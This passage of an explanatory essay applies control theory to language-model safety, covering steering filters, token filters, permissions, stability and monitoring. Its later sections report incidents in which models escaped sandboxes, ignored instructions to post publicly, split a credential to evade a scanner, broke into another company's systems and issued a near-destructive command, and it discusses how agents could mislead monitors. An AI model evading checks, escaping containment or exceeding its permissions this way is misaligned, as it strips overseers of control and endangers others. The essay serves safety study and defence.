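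Its first correct alarm came, on average, at token 7 to 12, depending on the model. Karnik and Bansal state that it flags harmful text 7 to 10 tokens before it appears, but the alarm's position alone doesn't show how many tokens later the offensive words came. At 50 tokens per second, ten tokens take a fifth of a second, which may be enough time for software to make a correction, but not for a person.

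They then applied the filter to prompts that had led to offensive replies without it. The share of replies that became inoffensive, averaged over three sets of prompts, was:

| Model | RL-BRT-Align | Sample-BRT-Align | Better of the two earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 84.8% | 84.7% | 33.4% |
| Llama2-7b | 73.1% | 70.6% | 48.4% |
| Ministral-8B | 69.4% | 66.5% | 38.0% |
| Falcon-7B | 54.0% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
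| gpt-oss-20b | 67.4% | 61.0% | 40.4% |

BRT-Align is clearly better than its predecessors on most models, but 15% to 46% of these replies stayed offensive even with the RL version. The safe set therefore isn't invariant, because the system often leaves it. The filter also made replies less relevant. In one example, Llama2-7b had begun to write about sexual violence, and after steering it asked how the reader would feel in the shoes of a "5000mm snowstorm".

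### Proofs about activations

BRT-Align has no proof that steering works, because V is a trained estimate. In *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025) prove a result about an idealised transformer whose layers form a continuous flow. Time in their model runs through the layers while the network computes one new token. A controller steers the first token's vector, and all the other vectors follow the model's own dynamics. The barrier function is a toxicity threshold minus a classifier's score for the last token's vector, which determines the next word.

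The controller influences the last token only indirectly, through attention. The same problem arises in the car example if we use the plain distance d as h, because braking changes the speed immediately but the distance only later. A second-order barrier function solves this by applying the condition to a combination of h and its rate of change.

The theorem states that a safe input always exists under two assumptions. The classifier's slope must not be zero at or beyond the edge of the safe set, and the first token must be able to push the last one in any direction. Silvestre and colleagues prove that, at any single state, the second assumption holds for almost every choice of attention weights. But their main corollary requires it to hold at every relevant state for the same weights, which doesn't follow. For example, at any fixed state y, w − y is non-zero for almost every weight w, but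 for every w it is zero at the state y = w. Singh and colleagues treat the corresponding property as a condition that must be certified.

The guarantee from Silvestre and colleagues requires a controller that can apply an input of any size at every layer. They didn't build such a controller or run experiments. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the technical assumptions mild, which is true of the assumptions about the classifier but not of this one. The guarantee also covers only the computation of a single token, starting from a safe state. The proof doesn't show that the computation of the next token starts from a safe state too.

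Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, prove a simpler result that applies to real models. They train a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations, to predict how toxic a text is. If w is the list of weights, x the activations and c the highest score allowed, any x with a score above c changes to

x − w · (w·x − c) / ‖w‖².

Suppose w = (3, 4), the score is 10 and the limit is 5. The shortest change that brings the score down to 5 is (−0.6, −0.8), which has length 1. Lu and colleagues' limit on drift from the assistant persona uses the same geometry.

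The proof guarantees that the corrected activations satisfy the probe in every layer where the method acts. The probe is learned, and is about 90% accurate for toxicity and 80% for negative sentiment. The guarantee would extend to the text only if the probe were right about every activation the model can reach, and Cheng and Amo Alonso acknowledge that such strong assumptions rarely hold. In their tests on three models, stricter limits produced less toxic and less negative text, but even the strictest didn't eliminate either. *BarrierSteer* (2026) also works on activations, using learned safety classifiers as barrier functions.

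### Filtering the tokens themselves

A designer can avoid most of these difficulties by controlling the text directly. *CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) adds a filter that removes unsuitable tokens before the software chooses one, so the model needs no retraining. The implementation uses Llama 3, with a separate language model to evaluate the text. In *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025), the filter can use any model that evaluates the desired quality.

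For a process that moves in steps, the barrier condition is usually

h(next) ≥ (1 − κ) · h(now),

with κ between 0 and 1. If the text scores 0.4 and κ is 0.5, the filter allows only tokens that leave the score at 0.2 or more. Software can enforce this exactly, because it chooses every token the model writes. The guarantee fails only if no token is acceptable. It concerns the score, however, and the score of an unfinished text can mislead. A novelist's villain may insult someone in a story that nobody would call abusive.

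*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* instead uses the probability that the finished text will be safe. This probability equals the average of its values after each possible next token, weighted by how likely the model is to write that token. At least one token must therefore leave it as high as before. If the probability could be computed exactly, a filter could allow only such tokens, and there would always be one available. When the reply ends, the probability is either 0 or 1. If it started above 0 and never fell, it must end at 1, so the reply is safe.

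With perfect forecasts, a very simple filter can guarantee a safe reply to any prompt that the model has some chance of answering safely. Almost all of the difficulty is in forecasting, and a learned forecast can be wrong.

### Filters that recover

Software can also discard a draft and send a refusal, so no draft is in the backward reachable tube until someone sees the text or a program acts on it. *RBCBF*, a 2026 method, goes back to an earlier point in the text and corrects the model's token probabilities from there. According to the paper's abstract, adversarial prompts can repeatedly drive a model back to unsafe text, and existing rollback methods involve a tradeoff between the quality of the reply and repeated violations.

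Deleting a draft doesn't help once an agent has acted, and refusing to act can itself cause harm. For example, a self-driving car that stops steering in front of an obstacle will hit it. Pandya and colleagues therefore define failure by outcomes, such as a collision or an overspent budget, and train a monitor together with a fallback policy, which they call ReGuard.

In one test of ReGuard, an agent manages a shopping basket of seven items worth $469.89. It can remove at most five before checkout, and the remaining items must cost no more than $50. An unguarded agent removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. Each removal lowered the total, so a filter that judged single steps would have flagged none of them. But the agent then had only two removals left, and the two cheapest remaining items cost $50.99 together ($34.00 and $16.99). It could no longer meet the limit, so it was already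 in the backward reachable tube two steps before checkout. It finished with items worth $118.98, while ReGuard, starting from the same basket, finished with items worth $40.94.

The shopping test had only eight starting baskets. ReGuard succeeded on seven, as did GPT-4o without special training, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct succeeded on five. A larger test required steering a simulated car past obstacles from a text description. ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 39.5% for GPT-5 on its minimal thinking setting and 85.2% for a similar controller that knew the car's true position.

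Pandya and colleagues also tested a monitor trained only to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. Pairing it with a competent fallback policy didn't substantially improve the success rate, because its alarms came too late. ReGuard's own monitor flagged only 56% of the actions after which its fallback failed to keep the car safe.

The equations for the value function define exactly which states are safe, but the trained network only approximates this function, and no proof bounds its error. Training also requires a reliable simulator of what happens. Such simulators exist for obstacles and shopping baskets, but it is hard to imagine one for a bot that advises someone on a divorce over several months.

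### When people are part of the system

Bajcsy and Fisac set out the general case in *Human-AI Safety* (2024). They model the interaction between people and an AI system as a game, and propose filters that monitor the AI while it runs and change its intended actions only as much as needed to ensure safety.

The set of safe states then depends on what the designer assumes users might do. If the designer assumes users may write anything, a guarantee covers every attack, but there may be no safe states. In the toy contest with alternating letters, even aaa is unsafe. If the designer assumes users will cooperate, more states are safe, but the guarantee no longer holds if someone doesn't cooperate.

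Pandya and colleagues had ReGuard give spoken-style advice to a simulated driver who made the final decision. They gave the guardrail the correct steering direction, so the test measured only how well it could persuade. With an ordinary driver, the failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. Although the car and the obstacles obeyed the same rules, it fell only from 67.8% to 57.1% with a driver who ignored advice unless it seemed especially urgent.

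### The gap between score and harm

A guarantee about a classifier's score covers harm only if the classifier recognises every harmful state. BRT-Align's classifier detects offensive language, which a politely written recipe for a nerve agent doesn't contain. On one test set of 3,000 jailbreak prompts written as harmful instructions, the classifier rated only 0.4% to 4.1% of the five models' replies as offensive before any steering. Some of the other replies may have been refusals or nonsense, but such a low rate is weak evidence of whether the models followed the instructions.

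The classifier used to train the filter was also used to measure whether steering had succeeded. A reply that lost its insults but kept its dangerous advice would count as safe. Karnik and Bansal recognise that offensive language is only one form of harm and suggest extending the method to others. A better test would also use human judges and a classifier that wasn't used to train the filter.

Searching for a high score makes the problem worse. Suppose a filter tries 100 changes that would all give a true margin of −0.1, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimated margin will be about +0.15. The filter will choose that change because of the error in its estimate, and the text will still be harmful. A minimal correction, by contrast, stops exactly at the edge of the allowed region, where a small error in the probe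 is enough to let harmful text through.

Errors also grow when inputs differ from the training data. Cheng and Amo Alonso tested this with a filter that makes models continue English text in Spanish. On text like the training data, an automatic classifier gave Gemma-2-2b's output an average probability of 0.91 of being Spanish. The average fell to 0.82 on poems, 0.61 on parliamentary debates and 0.29 on computer code. Llama-3-8B still averaged 0.89 on code, so the size of the drop depends on the model. Gemma often wrote French or Portuguese instead. A reader would notice the wrong language immediately, but a toxicity filter may fail in the same way without any visible sign.

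The developer can already see the model's whole state and lacks only a reliable way to tell whether that state is harmful, so better monitoring of the activations doesn't solve this. An attacker will also look for inputs that get misclassified. Karnik and Bansal leave adaptive attackers, who adjust to the filter, for future work.

### What a partial filter is worth

Such filters can be useful without a guarantee, at least when the harm is accidental. If a service produces 10,000 offensive replies a day and a filter corrects 73% of them, users receive 7,300 fewer.

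The same filter mainly delays a persistent attacker. Suppose attempts succeed independently 14% of the time without it and 3.8% with it. The filter then raises the average number of attempts needed from about 7 to 26, but the attacker still has about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. The delay helps if the service notices the failed attempts and closes the account. It helps much less if the attacker has a copy of the model to practise on, or if a single success is catastrophic, since even a small risk per attempt adds up over many attempts.

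A second filter helps only if it catches harmful replies that the first one misses. Two filters that each miss 10% of harmful replies will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same replies. Filters trained on labels from the same classifier will probably share many of its mistakes.

Each filter also adds false alarms. RL-BRT-Align flagged 25% of harmless replies on Llama2-7b, and a chatbot would be close to useless if its designer stopped every flagged reply. Raising the alarm threshold would spare some of these replies but let more harmful ones through. The right balance depends on what the filter does after an alarm. If it only sends the reply to a slower classifier for a second check, a false alarm does little harm and a designer can tolerate many of them. A designer should tolerate fewer if the filter cuts off replies, because a doctor asking about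 a drug overdose may need the answer to save a patient's life.

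## What changes when models use tools and work together?

An *agent* is a language model connected to software that carries out some of what it writes, such as commands to send a message or delete a file. Bhargava and colleagues thought that their description of a language model might also fit models with tools, but they didn't work out the details, which requires deciding what counts as part of the system.

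### The state outside the context window

When a model only writes text, its whole state is the text in its context window. But two agents with identical context windows will behave differently if one opens an empty folder and the other opens a customer list. An agent's state therefore has to include its files, its stored memories, the web pages it may open, the programs it has started, and the context windows of any models it exchanges messages with.

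Let s be the state of everything outside the agent's context window. While the agent writes, each new token changes only the text in that window. When it completes a tool call c, the software runs the call, which changes s to F(s, c), and appends the result to the text. The result depends on s, so whoever shaped s has some control over what the agent does next.

In the toy model of majority letters, suppose the software appends a letter from a web page after every letter the model writes. If the page contains only b's, the model switches from a to b after two visits, even if the page's author has never heard of the model. The same switch happens when a user types every second letter.

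OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test in which the company told a long-running model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions instead of the company's. Its *sandbox*, an isolated environment with limited access, should have prevented this, but after about an hour the model found a way around the restrictions, where earlier models had given up.

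Outside storage also weakens some of the limits on a model that only writes text. A sliding window drops old text, but an agent can save a note and read it back a week later. Starting each task with an empty context doesn't remove a bad instruction from a memory file. And a developer who records every token no longer knows the whole state, because some of it is on other people's servers.

### Limits on text and limits on actions

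When a model can use tools, limiting the text it can produce doesn't by itself limit its effects. For example, a designer can restrict a model to the answers "approve" and "refer to a person", but if "approve" pays an insurance claim, it may pay out $50 or $5 million. A short command can also start a long program, which the agent may have written over many earlier steps. Conversely, a model that can write any text can't directly change a database it has no access to.

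Permissions directly limit the effects that a model's outputs can have. Let A be the set of actions that the software will carry out, and R(s, A) the set of situations that some sequence of those actions can bring about from situation s. As with inputs to a model, removing actions from A can't enlarge R. An engineer can calculate R without a theory of the model by assuming that the model may write anything.

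Suppose an agent can issue refunds of up to $20 and the payment system accepts at most 50 a day. The agent can then pay out at most $1,000 a day, even if an adversary chooses every token it writes. One drawback is that a customer who is owed $25 has to wait for a person. The limit also doesn't restrict what people do after reading the agent's messages.

Permissions matter most when a model doesn't keep to its task by itself. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report on GPT-6.1 Astra, a model whose release OpenAI cancelled. According to the report, the model would proceed without asking the user's permission and at times turn to outside tools even when this might be unsafe. When separate software enforces permissions, it blocks such steps whatever the model writes.

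The calculation fails if the agent can do something missing from the engineer's list. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the assumed system boundary was wrong. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that sandboxing alone isn't enough for highly capable models. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and combines restricted sandboxes with virtual machines and barriers around the whole computing cluster.

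OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to escape from these systems. As with searches for prompts, one success proves that the outside is reachable, but a failure doesn't prove that it is unreachable. The test is still useful because the models can find gaps that the engineers overlooked.

### Input-to-state stability

Even within its permissions, an agent will make mistakes, and the designer needs to know whether they pile up. Let x(t) now be the system's deviation from the desired state at step t. In symbols, the system is input-to-state stable if

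‖x(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, t) + γ(D),

where D is the size of the largest disturbance so far. The term β is larger for a worse start but shrinks to zero over time. The term γ is zero without disturbances and grows with D.

Take the system x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + e(t), where the error e(t) is never larger than 1 in either direction. Half of the deviation disappears at each step and a new error comes in. Working through the steps gives

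|x(t)| ≤ 0.5^t · |x(0)| + (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.5^t · |x(0)| + 2.

If x starts at 10 and every error is +1, the next values are 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and 2.25, approaching 2. Errors of at most 1 therefore keep x within 2 of 0, apart from a remainder that shrinks to zero. If a share *a* of the deviation remained after each step instead of half, the bound would be 1/(1 − *a*), which is 10 for *a* = 0.9. There is no bound for *a* = 1.

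Much of the digital world has *a* = 1, since a wrong entry in a spreadsheet stays wrong until somebody corrects it. A designer can add the missing correction. Suppose an agent adds at most ten faulty files to a project each day, and a daily test finds and repairs half of the existing ones. This is the same equation with the numbers multiplied by ten, so the project will have at most about 20 faulty files in the long run. Without the test, it could have 1,000 after a hundred days.

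*Large Language Models in the Loop* builds a template for stability on this property. The survey covers physical and networked systems, such as vehicles and power grids, in which the language model acts as a slow supervisor. The model chooses settings every few seconds or minutes, and a fast conventional controller acts on them in between. The template has two main conditions:

- With ideal settings, the loop around the model is input-to-state stable.
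- The model's error, meaning the difference between its settings and the ideal ones, is bounded, at least in probability.

If small errors in the settings cause only small errors in the controller's actions, the whole system stays within a bound that grows with the model's error and with the time between calls to the model. The survey calls this "a design template, not a theorem", because anyone who builds such a system still has to prove that the conditions hold.

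Suppose a language model sets the target temperature for a thermostat. If the ideal target is 20 degrees and the model always chooses a target between 18 and 22, the room stays within roughly two degrees of the ideal. If the model answers late, the thermostat uses old information, and if a call fails, it keeps the last target. Engineers already have methods for both problems, because the same delays and lost messages occur with controllers on unreliable networks.

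Formal guarantees get weaker as the model controls the machinery more directly. If a model only writes controller code, engineers can verify the code before running it, and the usual proofs apply. If it adjusts the settings of a running controller, the controller's own guarantee may still hold. The survey finds almost no formal guarantees for models that send commands directly to a robot's motors.

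### Can a model's error be bounded?

For some outputs, the designer can impose a bound. If the thermostat rejects every target outside the range from 18 to 22 degrees, and the ideal target is 20, the error can't exceed two degrees, whatever the model writes. Designers can also bound steering angles, payments and other numbers with enforceable limits this way.

Plans are harder to bound. There is no agreed measure of how far a wrong plan is from the right one, so it isn't clear what a bound would limit. For example, "Close valve A, then valve B" and "Close valve B, then valve A" contain the same words, but one order may be safe and the other may burst a pipe.

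A bound that holds only in probability also allows large deviations. In the halving system, suppose that in 99.9% of steps the error stays within 1, but in the rest it reaches 100. After such an error, the deviation takes seven steps to fall below 3, so it is below 3 about 99.3% of the time. But over 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one such error is about 63%. That risk might be acceptable when controlling a greenhouse but not when driving a lorry on a mountain road.

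According to the survey, researchers can't yet treat a language model's error as a bounded disturbance in general. The model's output probabilities don't reveal its error rate, because it can be confident and wrong. The survey describes finding a bound as the most important open theoretical problem in the field and suggests three approaches: estimating the model's uncertainty, using separate models to verify its answers, and conformal prediction.

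Conformal prediction uses past cases to give a guarantee about the next one. Suppose a planning model gives every possible action a score for how unsuitable it seems. A tester looks up the score of the correct action in each of 99 past cases and uses the 95th lowest as a threshold. If the next case comes from the same source as the past ones, the score of its correct action is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked together. The correct action therefore has at least a 95% chance of scoring no higher than the threshold. The software keeps every action that scores no higher than the threshold and asks a person if more than one remains.

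This works for any model, since a poor one will ask for help more often. But the guarantee holds only on average over cases like the past ones, and an adversary can supply a different kind of case. The guarantee also limits how often the correct action is missing from the list, but not the damage when that happens, and the template requires a bound on the size of the errors.

A safety filter between the model and the machine can limit the effect of an error without bounding the error. This seems the more promising approach for physical systems, where a collision or an overheated engine is easy to define. It is less promising for an agent that writes contracts, where harm is harder to define.

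### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

In 2023, Bhargava and colleagues asked whether engineers could combine several models into a system that stays predictable. The system can still be unsafe even if each model is safe by itself. Suppose one agent can read customer records and write to a shared folder, while another can read the folder and send emails. Together they can leak a record without exceeding their permissions, though neither could do so alone. So the engineer has to calculate the reachable set for the whole group.

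A system that switches between stable controllers may not be stable either. For example, two controllers might each be designed to bring a pair of numbers (p, q) to (0, 0). Controller A replaces the pair with (2q, 0), and controller B replaces it with (0, 2p). Either one alone reaches (0, 0) within two steps. But if they take turns, starting with A at (0, 1), the pair becomes (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), and the nonzero number keeps doubling. A language model that switches between well-tested controllers could cause this kind of failure, and the survey reports that researchers have hardly analysed such switching.

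Control theory has conditions under which stable parts make a stable whole. The small-gain theorem gives one. Roughly, if two input-to-state stable systems feed into each other, both stay bounded as long as the product of their gains is below one. A system's gain is the factor by which it passes on the other's error.

Suppose two agents keep revising each other's work. If each one's error is at most 1 plus half of the other's, neither error exceeds 2 in the long run. If each one's error can instead be 1 plus 1.2 times the other's, errors can grow without limit, starting with 1, 2.2 and 3.64. Each agent would still look fine in a test with a flawless partner, because its error would be only 1. Applying the theorem to real agents would require measuring these gains, which again requires a measure of error in text.

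The survey found that researchers often use language models to coordinate groups of robots, vehicles and other agents, but almost never prove anything about the group's behaviour. One faulty agent may spread its error to the others before anyone detects it. Agents may also make decisions that are individually sensible but contradict each other. The main exception in the survey is drone swarms in which a model proposes routes and a separate program corrects them to prevent collisions. That program can measure the distance between two drones. The survey raises, but doesn't answer, the question of what the equivalent measurement would be for agents that exchange sentences.

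Agents can also influence each other when nobody has connected them. OpenAI quickly closed its model's unauthorised submission on GitHub, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen it and used the method. One of them was Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that the company Prime Intellect was evaluating, which credited the source. The effect was harmless and even useful, but an error or a malicious instruction could have spread the same way. An engineer who had tested both models separately would have had no reason to treat them as one system.

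### Models that watch other models

Another question from 2023 was how well one language model can learn to control another when explicitly trained to do so. A direct test would train a model to steer another towards chosen outputs and measure the share of starting states from which it succeeds. No one seems to have published such a measurement for frontier models, though companies do use models for the easier task of detecting problems and stopping a run.

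Stopping a model requires much less control than steering it, since a single command can work from every state. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI has a system called Control Room that cuts off model output within 35 seconds of a stop command. It acts on the computers that run the model and doesn't rely on each research task to shut itself down. Programs the agent has already started may keep running, and emails it has sent will still arrive.

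Many safety controls check one action at a time, so they can miss harm that builds up over several steps that are each acceptable on their own, as in ReGuard's shopping test. A monitor that keeps a running total of an agent's payments would catch some of these cases, because the state it checks includes the relevant history.

OpenAI found a less clear-cut example when its long-running model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login credential. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later, so the scanner never received it whole. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. A monitor that read the whole session could easily have detected the evasion.

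OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that follows the whole session. If the monitor detects that the model is getting around a restriction, it can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Training them to remember better kept the model aligned for longer, though OpenAI gives no figures.

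To test the safeguards, OpenAI ran the model again in a small set of situations where it had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. But the model didn't necessarily attempt the same actions the second time, so the two sets of runs are hard to compare. One of the missed actions was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on one machine. It did no damage because it timed out, but it could have done serious damage with wider permissions and a faster machine.

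OpenAI has since added more layers of monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes three. Probes look for patterns in the model's activations, reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript to decide whether a person needs to step in. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July incident, this system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

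That would have left plenty of time to act, but the test was fairly easy. OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring after this incident, and the test used a recording, whereas a running agent might notice the monitor and change its approach. An event in September is better evidence. A model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The model had already got out by then, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

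A monitoring system also needs a rule for alerts that nobody can resolve quickly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stronger safeguards at every stage of training. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company halts a flagged process unless its staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Stopping by default is right if a pause does little harm, which is usually true of training but not of an agent managing a power grid.

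An agent can also influence its monitor, because the monitor reads text that the agent wrote. If some text makes the monitor pass a harmful transcript, then "no alarm" is a reachable output, and the agent may find such text by accident or on purpose. AISI's simulation, in which a monitor missed more violations when it was also given the agent's reasoning, may be an example. Probes on the agent's activations are worth including because they don't rely on the agent's explanations being true, though the agent's text affects its activations too.

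### Safety cases

Engineers in other industries combine such evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For an agent, the context has to include its tools, its permissions and the other agents it can reach. An argument that a model is safe in a sandbox doesn't apply to the same model with access to a company's email.

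In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can easily match the rigour of those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability.

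The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines based on alignment training, containment and monitoring. In control terms, alignment training changes the system's dynamics, containment limits what it can reach, and monitoring with an automatic pause closes the feedback loop. The guidelines also recommend storing transcripts where nobody can alter them. A log file is part of the enlarged state, and an agent that can edit its log can hide what it did.

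The guidelines don't establish that a model will never leave a safe set, and they cover only training with reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. thezvi thinks they would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, but doesn't know whether they would be enough.

By November, OpenAI had introduced a safety-case process and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to public release. During training, when the company is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. As models get wider access, it depends more on their alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. This is hard to avoid because an agent without access to anything is of little use. But every added permission adds harmful actions that only the model's own behaviour, or a monitor that reacts in time, can prevent.
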